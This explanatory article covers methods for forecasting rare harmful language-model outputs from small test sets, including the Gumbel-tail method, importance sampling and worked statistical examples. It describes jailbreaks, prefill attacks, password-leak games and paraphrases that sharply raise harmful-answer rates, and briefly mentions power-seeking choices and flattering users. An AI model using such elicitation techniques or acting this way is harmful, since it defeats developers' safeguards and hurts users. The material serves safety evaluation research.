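# Forecasting the riskiest query in an AI deployment from a small test set

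## Why a small test can miss failures that appear in deployment

Before releasing a language model, a company usually tests it for unwanted behaviour by sending it a set of queries and checking whether any response contains, say, working instructions for a poison. These m queries are the evaluation set. The n queries that users send after release are the deployment set, and n is usually far larger than m. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate from the evaluation set how dangerous the worst query in the deployment set will be. The method calculates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates the pattern in the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries. A developer can therefore get a warning even when every response in the test was harmless.

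### What a clean test rules out

Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a thousand messages arrive in about 35 milliseconds. OpenAI's products had over half a billion active users at the time, and a year later OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* gave the number of users as more than one billion.

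Suppose a model produces no harmful responses to 1,000 test queries. If a share r of all queries leads to a failure, the chance of this result is (1 − r)^1,000. That chance is about 5% at r = 0.3%, so the tester can rule out failure rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. More generally, after m trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medical researchers apply it to drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, gives it for samples larger than 30.

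A failure rate of 0.3% means 300 failures in 100,000 queries. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot distinguish these cases. A model that fails on one query in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-query test without a failure, and then fails on roughly ten of every 100,000 queries in deployment.

The bound on the failure rate shrinks only in proportion to the size of the test. To bring it down to one failure in a million queries, a developer needs three million test queries without a failure, and at that rate 2.5 billion messages a day would still produce 2,500 failures a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example at a larger scale. Suppose that only one prompt in every hundred million is likely to get a forbidden request past a chat model's refusals. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no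 such prompt (the chance of even one is about 1%), while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. That may be tolerable for rude replies, but when a behaviour is so harmful that a single instance is unacceptable, a clean test of ordinary size gives almost no evidence about whether the model is safe to release.

### One query, many possible answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the query and the tokens already written. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, that answer appears in 9% of samples. A setting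 called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same query gets the same answer every time. Chat products normally run at higher temperatures.

The same query can receive many safe answers and then a harmful one. If one in a hundred responses to a query is harmful, a tester who samples 20 responses has an 82% chance of seeing no harmful ones. But if 500 users send that query, about five of them will get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that current safety evaluations look for inputs that lead to harm and pay little attention to the rare harmful answers that a single input can produce.

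Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the probability that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than a record of passes and failures. A query with p = 0.2 and a query with p = 0.000001 will probably both pass if the tester samples each once, although the first is 200,000 times as likely to produce the behaviour. The researchers found that many queries have elicitation probabilities above zero but below 0.01, even among jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Measuring p takes repeated sampling or a calculation from the token probabilities.

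### The upper tail, and why the maximum grows

Elicitation probabilities differ from query to query, and much of the danger usually comes from the few queries where they are highest. Two standard tools describe this upper end. The survival function S(p) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above p. If ten of the 1,000 queries in an evaluation set have elicitation probabilities above 0.002, then S(0.002) = 0.01. The tail quantile Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, so in this example Q(100) = 0.002. The same 1,000 queries give only a rough estimate of Q(1,000), because it rests on a single query, and no direct estimate of Q(100,000), which a developer expecting 100,000 queries needs.

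A small random sample can estimate an average well, but its maximum tends to be lower than that of a larger sample, because each added query can raise the maximum but never lower it. If S(x) is the probability that one query exceeds a value x, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds x is 1 − (1 − S(x))^n. For a value that one query in 10,000 exceeds, this chance is about 10% with 1,000 queries and more than 99.99% with 100,000. Let Q(n) be the value that one query in n exceeds on average. When n is large, the highest of n queries is above Q(n) about 63% of the time, so Q(n) is a sensible forecast of the maximum, which varies from one deployment to the next.

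The shape of the tail determines how fast the maximum grows. The table gives, for four textbook distributions, the value that one draw in n exceeds.

| Distribution | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.9999999 |
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 3.09 | 4.26 | 5.20 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 6.9 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Power law, S(x) = 1/x | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

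Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such maxima. Engineers use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood, for example. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns the highest of n independent draws from one distribution, shifted and scaled by suitable constants that may depend on n. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum converges as n grows, the limit belongs to one of three families, whatever distribution the draws came from. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet family. Distributions with a hard upper limit, such as the uniform, lead to the Weibull family. The exponential, normal and log-normal distributions all lead to the Gumbel family.

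In practice, a distribution with a Gumbel limit has a tail that falls off roughly exponentially. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of values above x is S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), which is very nearly e^(−(x−μ)/β) for x well above μ. Each rise of 2.3β in x then cuts the share tenfold. It follows that log S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x that a forecaster can extend beyond the data. The approximation may be poor at ordinary sample sizes. In the table, the exponential distribution climbs by 4.6 with every hundredfold increase in n, whereas the normal distribution climbs by 1.17 and then by 0.94, so its log S(x) curves even though it also has a Gumbel limit.

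### From rare tokens to risky queries

An earlier attempt to quantify rare failures came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a model produces one particular token when its inputs come from a fixed distribution. They ran their models at temperature zero, so each input had exactly one output and the only randomness was in which input was drawn.

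They used small models with one, two and four layers, and built eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random fragments of Python code ending in a colon. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true frequencies of output tokens, then picked 256 target tokens that the model produced between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each estimation method got only 65,536 model calls. With so few calls, plain sampling almost always returns zero, which gives no way to tell a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

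The methods that did best used importance sampling. Wu and Hilton drew inputs from an altered distribution in which the target token came up more often, then weighted each input to undo the alteration. If the altered distribution produces an input a thousand times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts for a thousandth. Their other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the rare event's probability from the fitted tail. It did worse than importance sampling, though its better version still clearly beat plain sampling. They remained interested in it because importance sampling requires finding inputs that trigger the behaviour, which may be too hard.

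They acknowledged the limits of this setting, in which every input token was independent of the others, unlike in real text, and the behaviour was a single token. In ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the work, they noted that a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same setting and reported that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returns zero. Their alternative searches the model's internal activations in stages, each conditional on the last. When they penalised over- and underestimates about equally, it beat the strongest earlier activation-based method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model.

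In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a paper in which they named Wu and Hilton's work as the closest to their own. Unlike Wu and Hilton, they studied commercial models and considered any behaviour that a checker can recognise in a response, such as correct instructions for making chlorine gas or a choice that increases the model's power. Wu and Hilton estimated the share of inputs that lead to an output. Jones and colleagues forecast this quantity too, calling it behaviour frequency, and added the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The worst-query risk corresponds to the most effective jailbreak that any user will try.

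Their forecast also needs no failures in the evaluation set, whereas importance sampling works by producing many of them. Schwarzer and Niekum consider this a practical advantage, since deliberately inducing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a short account for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

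The comparison depends on the pattern continuing, but the theorem does not guarantee that or determine which family, if any, a given model's values belong to. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family for the elicitation score ψ = −log(−log p), a transformation of the probability p that rises with p and has no upper limit. Their theoretical reason is an analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls in a regular way as the logarithm of the computing power rises. Searching more queries for the highest elicitation probability is also a kind of optimisation, so a similar regularity might hold. They offer this as intuition, and the main support for the assumption has to come from checking forecasts against held-out queries.

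The method also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues make this assumption to isolate the effect of scale, and they do not study what happens when the kinds of query change. They suggest that developers could come close to meeting it by building evaluation sets from past usage or a small beta test. This seems reasonable for a product whose users behave much the same from month to month, but it is doubtful for attackers, who, as the researchers acknowledge, may adapt their queries to the model.

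Even when evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, the small sample can miss types of query that appear in the large one. Suppose one query in 50,000 belongs to some dangerous type. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of that type, while a deployment set of 100,000 has about an 86% chance of containing at least one. If the evaluation set contains none, the forecast reflects only the other queries, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it may be far too low.

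## Measuring how likely one query is to produce the behaviour

The forecast starts from one number for each test query, its elicitation probability p. To define it, Jones and colleagues use a checker B, which gives a response o the value 1 if it shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it does not. For a query x,

p(x) = E[B(o)],

where the average E runs over all the responses the model might give to x, each weighted by its probability. The wording of the query is only one of the things that p depends on. The same words can have a different p if the developer changes the model, the temperature, the checker or the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation). At temperature zero p is either 0 or 1, which leaves a forecaster no gradations to work with.

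A query with a small p will usually pass a short test. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how often this happens. They sampled five responses from the open model Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, then sampled 150 more per prompt in a separate run. The overall share of unsafe responses was almost the same in both runs (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that had passed all five times, 790 failed at least once in the longer run.

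The short test therefore gave a good estimate of the average but did not identify the risky prompts, which is the information needed to forecast the worst query.

### Three measurements of the same thing

Jones and colleagues measured p in three ways for questions about dangerous substances. To illustrate each with a harmless example, suppose a system prompt gives a model the password "walnut" and forbids it to reveal it, and users try to talk the model into revealing it.

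The measurement that needs the least compute is the probability that the model answers with one fixed sentence that would count as a leak, such as "The password is walnut". A single forward pass, meaning one run of the model over the query and the sentence together, gives the probability of each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence. If the four words have probabilities 0.02, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.01, the sentence has a probability of 0.00003. The result has no sampling noise, and it can be as small as 10^−12, which is too small to measure by collecting answers. Because it leaves out "It's walnut", "Sure, the word is walnut" and every other leak, it is only a lower bound on the chance of a leak, possibly a very loose one.

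A second calculation, which takes just as little compute, gives only the probability of the key word given the words before it. In the example this is 0.01, more than 300 times the probability of the whole sentence. It leaves out the probability that the model begins with "The password is" at all, which is where a refusal would normally show up. The key-word probability is the right measure for an attacker who can prefill the answer, that is, write its opening words and have the model continue, as some services allow. For an attacker who cannot, it may greatly overstate the risk of this particular sentence, and it still doesn't count leaks worded differently.

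The third method is to sample many answers and measure the share that contain the key word anywhere. This comes closest to the real concern, since it catches any phrasing that includes the word. However, it misses a leak if the model describes the password as "the nut that looks like a small brain", and it wrongly counts a cake recipe that lists walnuts. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained the key word, to simulate attackers who did not know the answer.

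Sampling also takes much more computation. With 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, a tester has to generate and check a million answers, while the fixed-sentence method needs only 10,000 forward passes. Jones and colleagues therefore used the two calculated probabilities for most of their misuse experiments, which let them check forecasts against very large held-out samples. They used sampling only in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A later section reports how accurate the forecasts were in that experiment.

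Relying on hand-written target sentences limits what can be concluded from most of the results. A good forecast of the highest probability of one sentence across queries is evidence that extrapolation works for that quantity. It does not measure how likely a harmful answer is, because the model may have many other ways to give one. Angell and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, single out this reliance as the weakness their own estimates address.

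Schwarzer and Niekum used a password game much like the walnut example for their main language-model experiment, and it shows roughly how much a calculated probability can miss. Each password is one token long, and p is the probability that the reply's first token is the password, which one forward pass gives exactly. To check this measure, they also sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with four billion parameters. The model leaked the password in 388 of them, and in 170 of those (44%) the leak came only after the first token. Counting only first-token leaks therefore still gives the right order of magnitude here. The gap could be much wider in other settings, because this game's prompts push the model to open with the password.

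When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of a given answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could precede it, which a single forward pass cannot compute. Schwarzer and Niekum switched reasoning off when they computed p. For a model that users run with reasoning on, sampling is the more faithful method.

### Zero counts and lucky draws

Estimating the probability p of a harmful answer from t sampled answers gives a relative error of roughly 1/√(tp) when p is small. The error therefore depends on the number of harmful answers found, and hardly at all on the number of harmless ones. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that measuring a probability of one in 100,000 takes about a million samples. That would yield about ten harmful answers and an error of about 30% in either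 direction.

If none of the sampled answers shows the behaviour, the estimate is p = 0 and the elicitation score ψ = −log(−log p) is minus infinity, so the query can't be used to fit a line. (If every answer shows the behaviour, the score is plus infinity.) A single query with p = 0 doesn't affect the Gumbel-tail method, which uses only the ten highest scores, but the method fails if fewer than ten queries have produced any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues had this problem with some substances, and raised the number of answers per query for those from 100 to 500. They couldn't run their comparison forecast, the log-normal baseline, in the sampled experiment because it fits a distribution to all the scores and too many queries had no usable score.

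Estimates just above zero are unreliable too. With 100 answers, the smallest non-zero estimate is 0.01. A query whose true p is 0.0001 gets an estimate of 0 about 99% of the time, and otherwise an estimate at least 100 times too high.

Choosing the highest estimates introduces a subtler error. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 queries each have a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and a tester samples each query 100 times. By the binomial formula, about 18 queries will produce four or more harmful answers. The ten highest estimates will then almost certainly all be 4% or more, so every query in the fit will look at least four times as risky as it is. A line through those ten points would keep rising with the number of queries, although the true worst case is 1% at any scale.

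The inflation is worst when the true probabilities are close together or when each query gets few samples. It shrinks when the top queries have much higher true probabilities than the rest. For example, a query with p = 0.3 will seldom produce the behaviour in more than 40 of 100 answers. A tester can also remove most of the inflation by sampling the ten chosen queries again and discarding the estimates used to select them. The new estimates are unbiased for those ten queries, though the ten may not be the riskiest in the set.

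Since only the top ten matter, Jones and colleagues suggest that a tester could stop sampling a query once it looks unlikely to be among them. This could avoid a lot of sampling, but it might drop a dangerous query whose first few answers happened to be safe. Broadwater and Broadwater tried a related approach. They trained a classifier on the results of the five-sample test and on features of the prompts' text, then used it to rank the prompts that had passed. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the hidden failures, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth. That would help a tester who can take only a few more samples find some failures, but three quarters of them were further down the list. The classifier's scores also only rank the prompts and don't estimate p.

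### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured how often models that pass a single test still have a small chance of failing it. They tested five open models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, using 313 such requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with no jailbreak wording. For each request, they took each model's single answer at temperature zero, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. Another model, fine-tuned to grade answers, decided which ones were harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

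| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers sampled per request also changed which model looked safer. With few answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 the order reversed.

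The right-hand column is sensitive to mistakes by the grader. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B is reassuring because it implies a false-alarm rate of no more than about two in 100,000 on that model's answers, if the rate is the same for every request. The rate may be higher for models whose refusals are wordier or include some general information. Broadwater and Broadwater checked a different grader against one author's labels on 200 responses and found 80% agreement. About a fifth of the responses that grader marked as failures were not failures in the human's view. The false-alarm rate sets a floor under any sampled estimate of p, because the grader marks harmless answers as harmful at that rate even if the model never fails.

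### Importance sampling for a single query

Ten thousand answers per query is far too many for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduced the number by importance sampling, drawing answers from an altered version of the model that shows the behaviour more often. Wu and Hilton had previously applied importance sampling to inputs.

Write P(o | x) for the probability that the original model gives answer o to query x, and q(o | x) for the probability that the altered version does. The elicitation probability is the sum of P(o | x) · B(o) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(o | x) leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over answers from the altered version. With t such answers o₁, …, o_t, the estimate is

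p ≈ (1/t) · Σ B(oᵢ) · P(oᵢ | x) / q(oᵢ | x).

The estimate weights each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered version would. Harmless answers get a weight of zero. Suppose the original model leaks its password in one answer in 10,000, always in the same words, and the altered version leaks it in those words half the time. Each leak then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of 100 answers from the altered version are leaks, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, the correct rate. A hundred answers from the original model would almost certainly have contained no leak.

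The formula is right on average for any altered version that can produce every harmful answer the original can, but a single run can be inaccurate. If the altered version favours one kind of harmful answer and the original model favours another, most runs will miss the answers the original favours and come out too low, while an occasional run will include one with a very large weight. The ideal version would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original does, so that every weight would equal p, but building it directly would require knowing p already. Angell and colleagues instead adjusted the model's internal activations as it ran, without retraining it, and used a search procedure to pick the adjustment likely to give the smallest error.

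On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 of the altered version's answers generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall, and say that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They repeated the comparison for flattering the user's opinions and inventing facts, which can happen in reply to innocent questions. For both, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and the gains were larger for flattery, which was rarer.

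These comparisons test the method only where ordinary sampling also works. Angell and colleagues left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, which excluded more than four fifths of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Even a brute-force estimate of one in 1,000 is based on only ten harmful answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some importance-sampling estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4. At that rate, a tester would need about 200 billion ordinary answers to expect a single harmful one. Estimates this small may be right, but the experiment cannot confirm them. The method can also still return exactly zero, as it did for one request to Qwen2.5-7B.

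### Small changes of wording

Using an estimator that needs less computation, Angell and colleagues could measure how much p depends on phrasing. They had the model Grok-3 write 25 rewordings each of 309 requests (it refused to reword the other four), asking only for paraphrases, not for attempts to get round refusals. Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated p of about one in eight million in its original form and 0.28 in its worst rewording. The Qwen request with the estimate of zero had a rewording with an estimate of 0.14.

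These examples use the highest of 25 noisy estimates, so they could be partly due to chance. To check, the researchers sampled 100 ordinary answers to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewording for each of 100 requests. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. The differences are therefore real, although the worst of 25 rewordings shows a bigger change than a typical one would.

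A developer's benchmark that contains one careful phrasing of each request may have a much thinner upper tail than traffic from users who ask for the same thing in many ways. A forecast from the benchmark would then be too low. A later section describes the forecast that Angell and colleagues made using the reworded requests.

### Who can make the measurement

To alter a model's activations, a tester needs its weights, the numerical parameters that define it. Developers have these for their own models, but outside researchers have them only for open models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that automated graders make mistakes and that a capable, misaligned model might produce harm that a grader does not recognise. They tested only single questions, on models that do not reason before answering. The same formula could in principle extend to reasoning models, with its weight computed for the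 reasoning and the answer together.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only a model's completions. It starts from one completion, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours the rare behaviour. A statistical correction then recovers the original probabilities. They tried this on a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories, and looked for stories that were unusually hard to read. Using about 400 million tokens for each method, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than they could with direct sampling. An outsider could use the method wherever a service lets users resume a half-written answer. It works best with a score that changes gradually, as readability does. When a checker only gives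 a yes or no, almost every rewrite scores the same, so the scores can't guide the search towards the rare cases.

Liu and colleagues avoid the altered model differently, by generating many answers in parallel from the original model. They pause at intervals to copy the answers that seem likely to show the behaviour and drop some of the others. Suppose that 100 half-written answers each have a weight of 0.01 and that two of them seem to be heading for a leak. The procedure might replace those two with 25 copies of each, all with a weight of 0.0004, and thin the other 98 to 50 with a weight of 0.0196 each. The total weight is still 1, and a leak among the copies adds only 0.0004 to the estimate. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the procedure chooses which answers to copy, though a poor choice wastes samples. They choose using the model's internal activations,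 so this method also requires access to the model. If the developer later changes the definition of the behaviour, relabelling the saved answers with the new checker still gives a valid estimate. An altered model tuned to the old definition might hardly ever write answers that meet the new one.

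## Fitting a line to the riskiest queries and reading forecasts from it

Once every query in the evaluation set has an elicitation probability, the rest of what Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Almost all the computing goes into measuring the probabilities, so a developer who has saved them can make forecasts for many values of n with almost no extra computing.

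### The method step by step

All logarithms in these steps are natural logarithms.

1. For each of the m evaluation queries, compute the elicitation score ψ = −log(−log p).
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and keep the top k = 10.
3. Give the i-th highest score a survival estimate of i/(m + 1), as an estimate of the share of all possible queries that would score higher.
4. Fit the line log S = aψ + b to the ten points by ordinary least squares, with ψ as the explanatory variable.
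5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score Q_ψ(n) at which the line reaches S = 1/n.
6. Convert this score back to a probability: Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

As p rises from 0 to 1, −log p falls from infinity to zero. The second logarithm stretches the values of −log p near zero out to infinity. The table shows the effect on a few probabilities.

| Elicitation probability p | −log p | Elicitation score ψ |
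|---|---|---|
| 10^−12 | 27.6 | −3.32 |
| 10^−6 | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | −0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.60 |

Taking the square root of p halves −log p, which always adds 0.69 to the score ψ. Moving from 10^−12 to 10^−6 therefore raises the score as much as moving from 0.25 to 0.5. A line fitted to p or log p would eventually forecast a probability above 1, but a line fitted to ψ cannot.

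Jones and colleagues do not state how they estimate S in step 3. Schwarzer and Niekum inferred the rule i/(m + 1) from the paper's opening figure, whose points and line match it but not the simpler i/m. The standard justification is that m random queries, ranked by score, divide the population into m + 1 parts of equal average size, so on average i/(m + 1) of the population scores above the i-th highest. In a set of 1,000, the highest score gets S = 1/1,001 and the tenth highest gets 10/1,001. The true share above any particular score usually differs somewhat from this average, and these differences tend to make the forecast too high, as a later section explains.

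For the fit in step 4, write y_i for the logarithm of the i-th survival estimate, and write ψ̄ and ȳ for the averages over the ten points. The slope and intercept are then

a = Σ(ψ_i − ψ̄)(y_i − ȳ) / Σ(ψ_i − ψ̄)²

b = ȳ − aψ̄

The slope is always negative, because a smaller share of queries exceeds a higher score. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the direction of the regression matters. Regressing the scores on log S, instead of log S on the scores, gives a line on which ψ rises more slowly as queries become rarer, so the forecasts are lower.

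The method uses ten points whatever the size of the evaluation set, so the line describes the riskiest tenth of a set of 100 and the riskiest hundredth of a set of 1,000. With m = 1,000, the ten points run from one query in 100 to one in 1,000. A forecast for n = 100,000 extends the line to one query in 100,000, and on the logarithmic scale this extension is twice as long as the range the points cover. Using only the top ten keeps the safer queries from influencing the line, whereas the log-normal baseline fits a distribution to all the scores, but it also makes the forecast noisier. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast can change with the particular queries in the evaluation set, and that a small set may not reach far enough into the tail.

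### Solving the line for the score

By definition, a share 1/n of queries scores above Q_ψ(n). Putting S = 1/n into the equation of the line gives

log(1/n) = a·Q_ψ(n) + b

−log n − b = a·Q_ψ(n)

Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print this result as their equation 5 with the sign of b reversed, as −(log n − b)/a. In the example below, the printed version would give the riskiest of 100,000 queries a probability of 0.99999, while the correct one gives 0.40. The error is almost certainly only in the printed formula, since the reported forecasts could not have been accurate if computed with it.

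The formula becomes easier to read after the conversion back to probabilities. Step 6 implies that −log Q(n) = exp(−Q_ψ(n)), and substituting the solution for Q_ψ(n) gives

−log Q(n) = exp((log n + b)/a) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a)

The quantity −log Q(n) is a power law in n with the negative exponent 1/a. If the slope a is −2, then −log Q(n) is proportional to 1/√n, and a hundredfold increase in queries cuts it to a tenth. Dividing −log p by ten is the same as taking the tenth root of p, so the forecast for 100 times as many queries is the tenth root of the original probability. In general, Q(rn) = Q(n)^(r^(1/a)) for an r-fold increase in queries.

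Because the exponent is negative, −log Q(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the forecast for the riskiest query approaches 1. This happens with every evaluation set, however safe the model, since the ten scores always give a negative slope. The method's assumptions therefore guarantee a forecast that some query will eventually produce the behaviour almost every time, and the useful information about the model is how large n has to be before that happens.

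### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Suppose a developer has tested m = 1,000 queries and fitted a line with slope a = −2, on which one query in 1,000 reaches p = 0.0001. The score for p = 0.0001 is −2.22 and log(1/1,000) is −6.91, so the intercept is b = −6.91 − (−2)(−2.22) = −11.35.

Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.513, so the forecast score is −(11.513 − 11.348)/(−2) ≈ 0.082, which converts to a probability of exp(−exp(−0.082)), or about 0.40. The rule above gives the same answer, since the tenth root of 0.0001 is 0.40. Increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 100,000 therefore raises the forecast from 0.0001 to about 0.40, a factor of 4,000.

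Even if the line were exactly right, the highest of the 100,000 probabilities would fall between 0.25 and 0.74 in only 80% of deployments. A developer who forecasts 0.40 and then finds 0.70 has not necessarily made a bad forecast.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ that the developer chooses. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues find the number n' for which Q(n') = τ, and the frequency is then 1/n'. Equivalently, the developer can read log S from the line at the score for τ. For τ = 0.5 the score is 0.367, so log S = −2 × 0.367 − 11.35 = −12.08. The share is about 5.7 in a million, or one query in about 177,000. A deployment of 100,000 queries would have a 43% chance of including at least one. The behaviour frequency suits risks from a few queries that routinely produce the behaviour, such as a jailbreak that works more than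 half the time and can be shared.

The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of the n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

Aggregate risk depends on all the queries, so one point on the line is not enough to forecast it. Jones and colleagues instead simulate the deployment. For each of the n queries, they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and assign the elicitation probability at that quantile, meaning the value that a share u of queries falls below. They take this value from the evaluation set if u is less than 1 − 1/m, and from the line otherwise. With m = 1,000, a draw of u = 0.7 gives the value that 70% of the evaluation queries fall below. A draw of u = 0.99998 lies beyond the evaluation set and represents a one-in-50,000 query, for which the line gives a probability of 0.27. They then apply the formula to all n probabilities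 to get the aggregate risk of the simulated deployment.

In the example, about 100 of the 100,000 simulated queries would take their values from the line. These queries account for almost all of the 2.4 failures expected on average, while the other 99,900 or so, which use measured values, add about 0.01. The chance of no failure is about e^(−2.36), or 0.09, so the aggregate risk averages about 0.91. Its standard deviation across simulated deployments is about 0.08, because some include more very risky queries than others.

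A fresh test of 1,000 queries from the same distribution, each answered once, has only about a 2% chance of showing any failure. The developer's existing evaluation set was even less likely to show one. Its riskiest query fails once in 10,000 answers and the next riskiest about once in 450,000, so answering each query once would reveal a failure about 0.01% of the time. Yet the line fitted to that set's riskiest queries forecasts that deployment will probably produce at least one failure.

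The aggregate risk covers only one answer per query. If a user finds the worst query, which has a 0.40 chance of producing a harmful answer, and sends it five times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 92%.

### How much depends on the slope

The example assumed a slope of −2. The table changes only the slope, keeping the point at one query in 1,000 fixed at p = 0.0001. The last column assumes that the line also describes the queries below the top ten, which have little effect on its values.

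| Slope a | Tenth-highest probability in the evaluation set | Worst-query risk at n = 100,000 | Queries per query above p = 0.5 | Aggregate risk at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 × 10^−13 | 0.40 | 177,000 | 0.91 |
| −4 | 8 × 10^−8 | 0.05 | 31 million | 0.28 |
| −8 | 5 × 10^−6 | 0.006 | 970 billion | 0.07 |

The three evaluation sets have the same riskiest query, but the set with the most alarming forecast is the one whose other top queries look safest. In that set, which has a slope of −2, the tenth-riskiest query has a probability of about one in five trillion, compared with one in 200,000 in the set with a slope of −8. A wide gap between the tenth-highest score and the highest means that scores climb quickly as queries become rarer, and extending the line continues that trend. Lowering the probabilities of the less risky queries in the top ten therefore raises the forecast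 risk, because the spread of the scores is the forecast's only evidence about untested queries.

The slope also determines how large a deployment must be before the forecast comes close to certainty. The forecast for the worst query reaches p = 0.9 at 7.6 million queries with a slope of −2, 58 billion with −4 and 3.4 × 10^18 with −8. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025. If every message were a query of the tested kind, reaching these totals would take about four minutes, 23 days and nearly four million years, so the steepest line's eventual approach to 1 has no practical importance.

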